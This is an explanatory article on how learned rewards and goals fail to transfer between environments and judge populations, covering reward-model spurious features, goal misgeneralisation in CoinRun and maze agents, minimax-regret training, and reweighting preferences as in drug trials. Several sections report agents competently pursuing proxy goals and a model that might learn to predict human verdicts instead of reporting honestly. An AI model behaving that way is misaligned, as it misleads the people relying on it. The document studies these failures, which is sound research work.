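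The experiments gave each state-action pair its own feature, so assuming a weighted sum of features ruled out no reward that depends on state and action. A real system would need far fewer features and might omit something that matters. Suppose a learner models the taxi drivers' choices using travel time but not hard turns. In the source city, the main road takes 7 minutes and the side streets take 9, and drivers choose as if the main road's reward were higher by 3. A penalty of 1.5 per minute fits these choices perfectly, so no amount of data from this city could reveal the omission. In the city with a jam rate of 30%, both routes take 9 minutes, so the learner predicts an even split. In fact, 73% of drivers take the main road, which shows that the learned reward is wrong.

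### Do the demonstrators share one reward?

All these methods also assume that everyone the learner watches has the same reward. In a selection diagram, there may be a selection node on the dynamics but not on how people value outcomes. The simulations can't test this assumption, because the researchers gave all their demonstrators the same reward.

Data from people can sometimes refute the assumption that they share a reward. Cao and colleagues prove that when two environments differ enough, a reward that fits both demonstrators "either does not exist, or is identified" up to a constant. With 20 states and 5 actions, each demonstrator's policy provides 80 independent numbers, so two provide 160. A shared reward has only 99, because adding a constant to all 100 of its values doesn't change either policy. The data must therefore satisfy 61 constraints for a shared reward to fit. With only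 two actions in each state, there is only one constraint.

A contradiction can arise even when people's preferences are the same. The missing hard turns would produce one, and so would a single reward for "the main road", which would come out as −7 in one city and −9 in the other.

A perfect fit also doesn't prove that drivers in the two cities have the same preferences. Suppose drivers in the city with a jam rate of 30% have grown used to jams and give them a reward of −11 instead of −16. They value the main road at 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−11) = −7.5. A learner that assumes shared preferences combines this with the source city's value of −7 and infers a reward of −6.75 for a clear run and −9.25 for a jam. These rewards fit both cities exactly but are wrong for both groups of drivers. The car would take the main road even if it were always jammed, when drivers from either city would prefer the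 side streets. The error arises because the learner attributes the difference between −7 and −7.5 to jam rates alone, although the drivers' preferences also differ.

Such errors are likely whenever preferences vary with the environment. People who hate traffic jams may move away from congested cities, leaving a more tolerant population even if nobody's preferences have changed. Drivers may also judge a delay against what is normal where they live, so a 16-minute trip could seem very long in one city and ordinary in another. The reward for an outcome then depends on the environment's dynamics, and no fixed reward for travel time is right everywhere. Cao and colleagues motivate their work with the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when policy does, so a forecaster needs to know the preferences behind them. If people adapt in these ways, those preferences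 also change with the environment.

Observing a third city could help, because its drivers may not fit the rewards inferred from the first two. It would be more direct to watch the same people under different dynamics, for instance by having Pittsburgh drivers use a simulator with several jam rates. The firm then wouldn't mistake differences between residents for effects of the roads. But an afternoon in a simulator shows how people react to unfamiliar jams, while the car's future passengers may have lived with theirs for years. If those passengers have adapted, the firm needs evidence about their preferences, no matter how accurately it has learned those of the Pittsburgh drivers.

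## Features and goals that coincide with the intended ones only in training

Suppose passengers in the two cities want the same things from a ride, but in the source city every smooth ride is also slow. Given a choice between a smooth, slow ride and a jerky, fast one, passengers there choose the first 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the smooth, slow ride's reward is therefore higher by 2, but the comparisons don't show how much of that difference comes from smoothness and how much from slowness. The second city has a new motorway, where a ride can be both smooth and fast.

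| Reward for smoothness | Reward for slowness | Source: choose smooth and slow over jerky and fast | Target: choose smooth and slow over smooth and fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 27% |

All three rewards fit the source data perfectly, however many comparisons the firm collects there. Knowing the target's dynamics doesn't help either, because the uncertainty is about what passengers value. A reward model for text has the same problem whenever two qualities of an answer usually occur together.

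### Five assumptions for learning from comparisons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat reward modelling as a problem of causal inference. The treatment is a prompt x with two answers, y and y', and the outcome L is 1 if the person prefers y and 0 otherwise. For every prompt and pair of answers, each person has a potential outcome L(x; y, y'), the choice they would make if shown them. The data contain only the choices people made, and the reward model has to predict the others. The table gives the assumptions that make this prediction possible, with examples of how each can fail.

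| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the person would make for that prompt and pair | The choice also depends on what the person read just before |
| Unconfoundedness | Who judges a text is unrelated to how they would judge it | Users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves |
| Positivity | Every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing | Almost all possible texts never appear |
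| Latent sufficiency | A set of underlying features captures everything in a text that affects its reward | The model leaves out a feature people care about |
| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing | Answers about work are almost always formal |

Under the first three assumptions, the share of people shown a pair who chose y equals the share who would choose y if everyone were shown the pair. The inverse sigmoid function then converts that share into a difference in reward, as it converted 88% into 2.

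Since positivity cannot hold for text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with the last two assumptions. They prove that

E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L | zˣ, zᵀ, z'ᵀ],

where zˣ stands for the features of the prompt, such as its topic, and zᵀ and z'ᵀ for the features of the two answers, such as accuracy and tone. A learner can therefore predict the choice between two answers nobody has seen from the average choice between answers with the same features. The prompt's features matter even though both answers share them, because they affect what people want. For example, people usually want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

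Latent positivity is still hard to satisfy. With five yes-or-no features for the prompt and ten for each answer, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. No developer can collect enough comparisons for each, so a reward model also needs a built-in assumption about how features combine, such as that their effects add up. The model must also learn the features, because nobody can list everything people care about in a text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it may then rely on length or formatting instead of the qualities that matter. They also note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

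Even an imperfect correlation between features can do harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices between answers from a reward equal to ¼ of the truthfulness score plus ¾ of the instruction score, and trained standard reward models on the texts and choices alone. They varied the correlation between the two scores in training, then tested the models on new pairs with either the same correlation or a negative one.

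| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see almost no difference between these models. Suppose a model learned the two weights the wrong way round. If truthful answers also tend to follow instructions, it will rank most pairs correctly. But if one answer scores 5 for truthfulness and 1 for following instructions, and the other scores 1 and 5, their true rewards are 2 and 4, while the model gives them 4 and 2.

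The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. Correlated training data explains only part of the gap in that row, because the model trained on uncorrelated features also did worse on the second test. This may be because two answers' rewards are closer when each is strong where the other is weak, which makes the better answer harder to identify. More data would eventually have corrected the models because the correlation was never perfect, but it would not help in the taxi example, where smoothness and slowness always occur together.

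### Users who judge answers to their own prompts

Developers often collect preferences by letting users type a question and choose between two answers, so the people who judge answers on one topic may differ from those who judge answers on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding due to user-specific objectives, and say they are the first to address it explicitly in preference learning.

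The medical experts and lay users from earlier choose the detailed answer 80% and 30% of the time. If experts write 90% of the questions about rare diseases and 10% of those about colds, the detailed answer wins 75% of comparisons about rare diseases and 35% of those about colds. A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn to reward detail more for rare diseases than for colds, although neither group's preferences depend on the disease. A lay user just diagnosed with a rare disease would then get an answer full of jargon.

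If the developer assigned questions to judges at random, and half the judges were experts, the detailed answer would win 55% of comparisons on both topics. The developer could instead record which judges are experts and learn a separate reward for each group, but each group must have some chance of judging every combination of features. If lay users never ask about rare diseases, the developer can't learn which answers they prefer on that topic.

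Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in two parts. In one, people had written requests for help and chosen the more helpful answer. In the other, people had tried to provoke harmful answers and chosen the more harmless one. Other researchers had added artificial labels to each part for the opposite objective, so the test could check whether a model predicted, for example, which answer to a harmful request was more helpful. The reward models received the judge's objective as an input.

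When the objective always matched the type of prompt in training, every model scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches, and rose further for a model that used one representation of the text for both objectives, with a separate output for each. The best model also had a second network trained to predict the judge's objective from that representation, and training penalised any information in the representation that made this prediction easier.

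The penalty helps because it discourages the model from treating the type of prompt as a cause of the reward. This assumes that the type of prompt doesn't affect what people want from an answer, which would be wrong if they wanted something different from answers to harmful requests. Developers also seldom know what objective a user had in mind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons or inferring objectives from other information about them, but place more emphasis on collecting data in which developers deliberately vary the features.

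### Learned rewards that rely on the wrong feature

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found rewards of this kind in simple settings. They trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block. The network learned to predict 1 whenever no goal block was visible, because the agent hid the block by covering it. When the researchers removed the block, the predicted reward was still close to 1. In the video game Seaquest, another network predicted the reward mainly from the score display.

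A wrong feature does not always lead to wrong behaviour. Michaud and colleagues put a second goal block in the grid, so that one was still visible when the agent covered the other. The learned reward for reaching a goal fell to about 0, but it was slightly negative everywhere else, and agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They would have failed if the grid had contained an object that made all the blocks disappear.

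Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that accuracy on held-out comparisons can reveal little about a learned reward. They learned rewards for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each task, then trained robots on those rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
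|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured a spoon that was further back rather than closer to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Part of the problem came from optimisation, which led the robots into situations the comparisons did not cover. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved performance in the reaching task.

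Reward models for language also rely on incidental features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard models scored longer answers markedly lower in mathematical reasoning. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers added "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training answers, for example 40%. A standard reward model was generally less accurate on natural answers than the other methods they compared, especially when the share was high.

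In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models transfer between datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each one, they trained a small language model on correct preference labels, used it to label more comparisons, and trained a larger model on those labels. This setup models people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They tested both models on new comparisons from the same dataset and on the other two datasets about the same trait (helpfulness or harmlessness).

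Improvement on the source dataset did not reliably predict improvement elsewhere. For example, a large Llama model trained on UltraFeedback beat its small teacher by 1.7 percentage points on that dataset and by 5.8 on a second, but by only 0.6 on a third. Across all the experiments, the larger models scored an average of 1.0 point lower on the source dataset and 6.4 points lower on the others than the same models trained with correct labels. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the small model's imperfect labels. The remaining 5.2 points reflect the difficulty of moving between datasets, which correct labels would not have removed.

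These results do not show that incidental features caused the failures. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles, instructions to judges and perhaps in what the judges wanted, and Le and colleagues did not separate these influences.

### New comparisons or outside knowledge

One way to correct a reward model is to train it on examples in which the competing features do not occur together. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this with artificial comparisons. Some pairs of answers differ mainly in one quality that matters. In other pairs, neither answer addresses the question, and the pair is labeled a tie. If the model has learned to reward bullet points, these ties train it not to reward them in an irrelevant answer. A person or another model must first decide which qualities matter.

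Other methods rely on assumptions about which features will carry over. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can recover the features that matter from the data, provided the texts arose from relevant and irrelevant hidden variables as their model assumes. Le and colleagues assume that a language model already has broadly useful features before it learns any preferences. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the model for moving its internal representation of an answer away from the original. In the UltraFeedback example, it raised the larger model's advantage over its small teacher on the third dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, but in one transfer the larger model was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher.

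*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge to extend a robot's reward to new objects. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The language model compares the demonstration with behaviour the person did not prefer and infers an intention, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later finds modelling clay, the language model identifies it as playing the same role as the paintbrush. The robot then scores the clay with the reward it learned for the paintbrush, without retraining. Matching by appearance might instead have paired the paintbrush with a scrubbing brush, and matching by name might have paired it with a toothbrush.

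Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward identified which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks, carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill. The other methods included the same language model without the inferred intention. GIFT also gave sensible rankings for a real robot arm.

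The demonstration alone could not show whether the robot should pack the clay, because packing a paintbrush also fits the intention "set aside painting supplies", under which the clay should stay behind. GIFT chooses between the two intentions using the language model's estimate of what people usually mean, so it will fail for a person who means something unusual. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred intention can be too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT does not yet hold back when the inference is uncertain. The robot also received written descriptions of the objects, which real cameras would not provide.

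### Agents that learn the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it received in training was correct. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which they had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the agents learned to head right instead of seeking the coin. In another task, agents trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.

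In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Saying that the agent has a "goal" means only that it behaves as if it were pursuing one. Goal misgeneralisation can be harder to detect than a faulty reward model. Researchers can give a reward model artificial inputs and read its scores, as Michaud and colleagues did, but they usually have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour.

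In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved when an agent can learn a goal that coincides with the intended one only in training. They consider an agent that faces many levels, such as mazes with different layouts. The designer has a true goal, but the agent could instead pursue a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. Total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose more than C of the true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share in use.

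Standard training maximises the average reward over the training levels, and in practice stops when the agent is within some small distance ε of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, an agent can meet this standard, pursue the proxy perfectly and lose more than βC in use. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of training levels. An agent that always runs right earns 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may well produce this agent. If the coin is elsewhere in 90% of the levels it meets in use, the agent loses 0.9 on average. If no training level is distinguishing, such a loss is possible even when training reaches the best possible average.

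The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The agent that always runs right has a regret of 1 whenever the coin is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting such levels until the agent learns to follow the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε in use, whatever the mix of levels.

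The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy could then in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of them. If the agent can see only part of the level, the bound must also allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

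### How the guarantee fares in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three sets of small mazes. In the first, a mouse sought cheese that was usually in a corner, and in the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the coinciding one called for different behavior. This share ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and they also tried training with none of these levels and with only these levels.

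In the corner and key tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish task, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so there is no single safe proportion.

Regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them produced the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which edited difficult levels to create similar ones and was given the best possible score for each level, was robust in all three tasks whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. When training contained none, methods of this kind succeeded only if their edits could create some.

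The best possible score is rarely known in real applications, so the experiments also estimated regret using the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level. With that estimate, the level-editing method did worse than standard training in the key task. If an agent has always wasted time on surplus keys, its best past score is no higher than its current one, so its estimated regret is zero and the adversary ignores the level.

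The guarantee also requires the reward to be reliable in the unusual levels. This limits its use for learned objectives, because the adversary looks only for levels where the agent earns less of the given reward than it could, and so can't detect that the reward itself is wrong. If the taxi firm's reward model attributes passengers' satisfaction to slow driving, minimising worst-case regret will produce a car that drives slowly on every motorway.

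### When training does not decide between two goals

Sometimes no available training case can separate two goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions used in training. They prove that if a training method could produce any of the agents that perform optimally in such an environment, it could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

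Their main concern is honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The model might learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, but to different answers when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The developers can't add such cases to the training data because they don't know the right labels.

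The theorem applies only to a training method that favours none of the agents that perform equally well in training. Actual methods favour some over others, and a developer who knew which could predict the goal an agent would learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions for agents that learn two tasks in succession. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a different object. Afterwards, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which object it reached first. They studied 298 agents, including some that trained with an irrelevant object in the maze.

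The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, preferred other crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred other red objects to other diamonds. Preferences from the first task also tended to persist after the second.

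To explain these patterns, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Each stage of training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features, with more going to those the network learns easily. The table shows a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at zero and the fixed level is 1.

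| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is therefore already worth 0.5, so the second stage adds only another 0.5, divided between red and cross. This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent training was on crosses. If the stages were reversed, it would choose the cross. The order would make no difference if the two goals had no feature in common. Brown and Young also found that order had a strong effect on their agents only when the goals shared a feature.

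Over all the agents, however, the order of the goals mattered much less than which goals they had trained on. The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7% of cases. A version without the order of the stages was correct in 87.1% of cases, and one based only on the last stage in 77.3%. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. They tested only one type of network and one training algorithm, in mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of tasks.

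Evidence of this kind could justify trusting an agent whose training was consistent with two goals, but only if the evidence came from similar agents and goals. The preference for crosses over colours, for example, is specific to Brown and Young's networks and images, and is no evidence of whether a language model will learn to be honest or to predict human verdicts. Without such evidence, trust has to rest on training cases in which the possible goals call for different answers and the correct answer is known.

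The taxi firm can easily obtain those cases. Asking a few dozen passengers to choose between a smooth, fast ride and a smooth, slow one should be enough to tell the three rewards in the first table apart, while a million more comparisons from the source city would not be. But the firm would only have a reason to ask if it suspected that slowness might be the reason for its passengers' choices.

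## Carrying preferences from one group of judges to another

A few dozen passengers' answers help the taxi firm only if its other passengers want much the same things. Epidemiologists face this problem whenever a drug trial enrols patients unlike those doctors will later treat. Lesko, Buchanan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generalizing Study Results* that even a flawless trial usually gives the wrong average effect for a target population unless its participants are a random sample of that population.

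The averages differ because of effect modifiers, variables that the size of an effect depends on. Age was one in the Los Angeles trial. When people judge a chatbot's answers, an effect modifier is any trait that changes which answer a person prefers, such as expertise.

### Weighting judges like trial patients

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) sets out conditions for applying a trial's results to people who did not take part. Exchangeability requires that people with the same measured traits would have the same average outcome under each treatment, whether or not they joined the trial. Positivity requires that people with each relevant combination of traits had some chance of joining. The paper calls exchangeability "strong and untestable", so researchers must defend it with knowledge of the subject. The remaining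 conditions concern the trial itself, and randomisation normally secures them.

Researchers can then average the trial's results across combinations of traits, weighting each combination by its share of the target population. Epidemiologists call this standardisation, and the transport formula for New York's age groups is an example.

Weighting is another way to get the same answer. Researchers combine the trial data with a sample from the target population and estimate p(X), the probability that a person with traits X belongs to the trial. They then weight each trial participant in proportion to (1 − p(X))/p(X), the inverse odds of being in the trial. Cole and Stuart used a similar method to generalise the results of an HIV trial in 2010, and Westreich and colleagues later described the version for a target population separate from the trial's. Doubly robust methods combine standardisation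 and weighting, and need only one of the two underlying models to be correct.

None of this work is about preferences, but the same calculation applies if the outcome is the answer a judge chooses. Suppose 80% of novices and 30% of experts prefer the more cautious of two answers. A developer has 100 judges, 70 of them novices, so the cautious answer gets 56 + 9 = 65 votes. Only 20% of the product's users are novices. If the developer adds a sample of 100 users to the data, the novices consist of 70 judges and 20 users, and the experts consist of 30 judges and 80 users.

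| Judges | Number | Weight | Votes for caution | Weighted votes for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70 | 20/70 = 0.29 | 56 | 16 |
| Experts | 30 | 80/30 = 2.67 | 9 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | | 65 | 40 |

The majority reverses, as it did for the detailed medical answers. A developer could apply the same weights to the comparisons when training a reward model, or train that model with expertise as an input and average its predictions over the users.

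Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on the few judges who resemble the users. The 100 weighted votes carry about as much information as 46 unweighted ones. Researchers often cap extreme weights for this reason. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* weighted 51,274 trial participants, whose median age was 60, to resemble a population of 5.7 million with a median age of 63, and capped the weights at the 99th percentile. A cap makes the estimate more stable but gives the rarest kinds of participant too little influence.

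Weighting also cannot correct for the way being a judge changes a person's preferences. Dahabreh and colleagues assume that taking part in a trial changes outcomes only through the treatment. A person paid to compare two medical answers side by side may prefer the thorough one, but would want the short one when worried and reading on a phone.

### Two trials of one drug

Researchers can rarely compare a transported result with a trial in the target population, but they could for a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2003, Meis and colleagues found a large benefit among American women who had already had a premature baby. American regulators approved the drug on condition that a second trial confirmed the result. That trial, PROLONG, followed the same protocol, recruited many of its participants in Eastern Europe and found no benefit. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

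Many researchers suspected that the drug worked in the first trial because the women there were at higher risk. In *Clarifying contradictions*, Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025) tested whether measured differences between the women in the two trials could explain the conflicting results. They used ten characteristics, including previous premature births, age, ethnicity and smoking, to predict each trial's result from the other's data. The table shows effects as changes in the risk of premature birth, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

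| | Meis | PROLONG |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 463 | 1,708 |
| Risk with placebo | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| Risk with the drug | 36.3% | 23.1% |
| Effect, adjusted for differences between the arms | −17.5 (−27.2 to −7.8) | 1.0 (−3.1 to 4.8) |
| Effect predicted from the other trial | 5.2 (−17.3 to 18.1) | −18.6 (−55.9 to 8.8) |

Adjustment did not reconcile the trials' results. The Meis data still predicted a large benefit in PROLONG, and the PROLONG data predicted none in Meis. Virkud and colleagues suspect that an assumption failed, perhaps because the data lacked an important effect modifier.

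But the predictions were too imprecise to prove this. The interval for PROLONG runs from a very large benefit to a moderate harm and includes the effect PROLONG found. One reason is that the two groups of women overlapped so little. Non-Hispanic White women made up 88% of PROLONG's participants, but Meis included only 113 of them. Predicting the effect in Meis meant using 114 non-Hispanic Black women in PROLONG to represent the 59% of Meis participants who were non-Hispanic Black.

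A much larger comparison suggests that measured traits often leave differences unexplained. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. They predicted one site's result from another's data, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The prediction intervals contained the actual result less often than they should have. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work programmes in which such traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

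Jin and colleagues did find a way to allow for the remaining, unexplained difference between two sites. On a standardised scale, it was usually smaller than the difference in measured traits. Intervals widened on that basis were reliable, and much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst case. But the laboratories were all trying to run the same experiment, and Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. Moving from hired annotators to the general public is a change of that kind.

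A developer can still ask how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change a decision. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* recommends this approach for trials, because the data cannot show the influence of an unmeasured effect modifier. In the example above, where 40% of users are expected to prefer caution, the decision changes only if unmeasured traits raise that share by more than 10 percentage points.

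### Should the judges be a representative sample?

Epidemiologists disagree about whether a study's participants should be representative of a population. In 2013, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch argued that researchers who want to understand causes should avoid representative samples. Biologists choose mice that are as alike as possible, rather than representative of all mice, because uniform animals make a cleaner comparison. Some researchers agreed in published replies. Others, including Ebrahim and Davey Smith, objected that selective participation can itself distort a study's results, and that public health also needs facts about actual populations.

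For preferences, the answer depends on whether the developer knows which traits matter. Suppose 2% of users are blind and need different descriptions of images. A representative sample of 1,000 judges would include about 20 blind people, so the developer could estimate how often blind users prefer a given description with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Recruiting 200 blind judges would reduce the margin to about 6 points, and the developer could weight their judgments to count for 2% of any overall average. This example supports Rothman and colleagues' view.

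Representative samples are useful because they account for traits nobody thought to record. A random sample of users contains those traits in roughly the right proportions, so its average is right even if the developer doesn't know why people disagree. This holds only while the users stay the same. If the product spreads to another country, the developer does need to know why people disagreed.

### The scale on which an effect is constant

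Whether women at lower risk had less to gain from the drug depends on how its effect varies with risk. If the drug lowered every group's risk by the same number of percentage points, the PROLONG women would have gained as much as the Meis women. The table applies three assumptions about how the effect varies to the Meis results and PROLONG's placebo risk of 21.9%.

| What stays the same in both trials | Predicted risk with the drug in PROLONG |
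|---|---|
| The difference in risk (−18.6 points) | 3.3% |
| The ratio of the risks (0.66) | 14.5% |
| The ratio of the odds (0.47) | 11.6% |
| Observed | 23.1% |

With a constant risk ratio, the expected benefit falls from 18.6 points to 7.4, so lower risk could explain a smaller benefit but not the absence of any benefit. Huitfeldt and colleagues, and later Colnet and colleagues, argued that the choice of scale should depend on how a treatment works. A drug that prevents a fixed fraction of cases has a constant risk ratio. If a drug instead causes illness in a fixed fraction of people who would have stayed well, the proportion who stay well falls by a constant ratio.

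The same choice arises with reward models, which these epidemiologists do not discuss. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose adding sources to an answer raises its reward by 1 for everyone. Someone who used to choose that answer over another 50% of the time now chooses it 73% of the time, a gain of 23 percentage points. Someone who used to choose it 88% of the time now chooses it 95% of the time, a gain of 7. A developer who saw only win rates might conclude that the second person cares less about sources.

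Pooling judges who disagree can also make a reward model underestimate improvements. Suppose half the judges start with a reward difference of +2 in the answer's favour and half with −2, so it wins 50% of comparisons. Adding sources raises the difference by 1 for every judge, which brings the answer's win rate to 95% in the first half and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. A reward model that can't distinguish between the judges infers a gain of only 0.45. In a target group where every judge starts with a difference of 0, it would predict that the answer with sources wins 61% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because of this behaviour. The error can change decisions, because improvements look smaller on topics that divide the judges.

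Average rewards and average votes can even rank two answers differently. If a quarter of judges choose the cautious answer 99% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time, it gets 47% of the votes and loses. But its average reward is 0.5 higher than the other answer's, because the first group's preference is very strong on the logit scale. A developer therefore has to decide which average to carry over. Averaging rewards gives more influence to judges who feel strongly, but also to judges who merely choose more consistently.

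### When nobody recorded who the judges were

Weighting judges by expertise is impossible if nobody recorded their expertise. It is then part of the hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but does not appear in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a standard reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by a Borda count (recounted in *AllotNet*, Nowak 2026). In this voting method, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it.

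Suppose 55% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Every pair appears equally often, and judges always choose the answer they rank higher.

| Answer | Share of judges who prefer it to the others | Borda score per judge | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% over B, 55% over C | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 45% over A, 100% over C | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% over A, 0% over B | 0.45 | −0.99 |

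B gets the highest reward even though most judges prefer A to B. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted total wins match its actual total. B wins every comparison with C, which raises its reward above A's. The trained model predicts that 63% of judges prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

If C is dropped, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A's reward is higher by 0.2. This could happen if the developer switches to a language model that never writes answers like C. Even with C in the data, A overtakes B once judges compare those two more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. So judges with the same preferences can produce different learned rewards, depending on which answers they are asked to compare and how often.

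Nobody ranks B last, while 45% of judges rank A last, so a developer looking for a compromise might well prefer B. But nobody chose this rule, and how it ranks A and B depends on an answer that is not under consideration.

A different mix of judges can also change the result. In this example, A comes first once its supporters exceed two thirds of the judges. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove more generally that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled reward ranks everything as that group does. Their result gives the same threshold here.

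Pooling preferences from different groups preserves what all the groups agree on. Lin and Brown prove that if everyone considers safety more important than their other aims, the pooled reward ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. They trained reward models for simulated robots on preferences from users with different goals, with the majority supplying ten times as much data as the others. The models gave higher rewards to safe movements than to unsafe ones, but also gave extra reward for the majority's favourite speed or direction. Adding such a reward to a new task would therefore push the robot towards the majority's goal as well as safety.

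Lin and Brown avoid this by learning a range of safe skills that suit different users and training the robot to combine them for the new task. In simulations, this greatly reduced safety violations, and the robots performed about as well as others trained with the true safety reward. The method relies on the users sharing a standard of safety.

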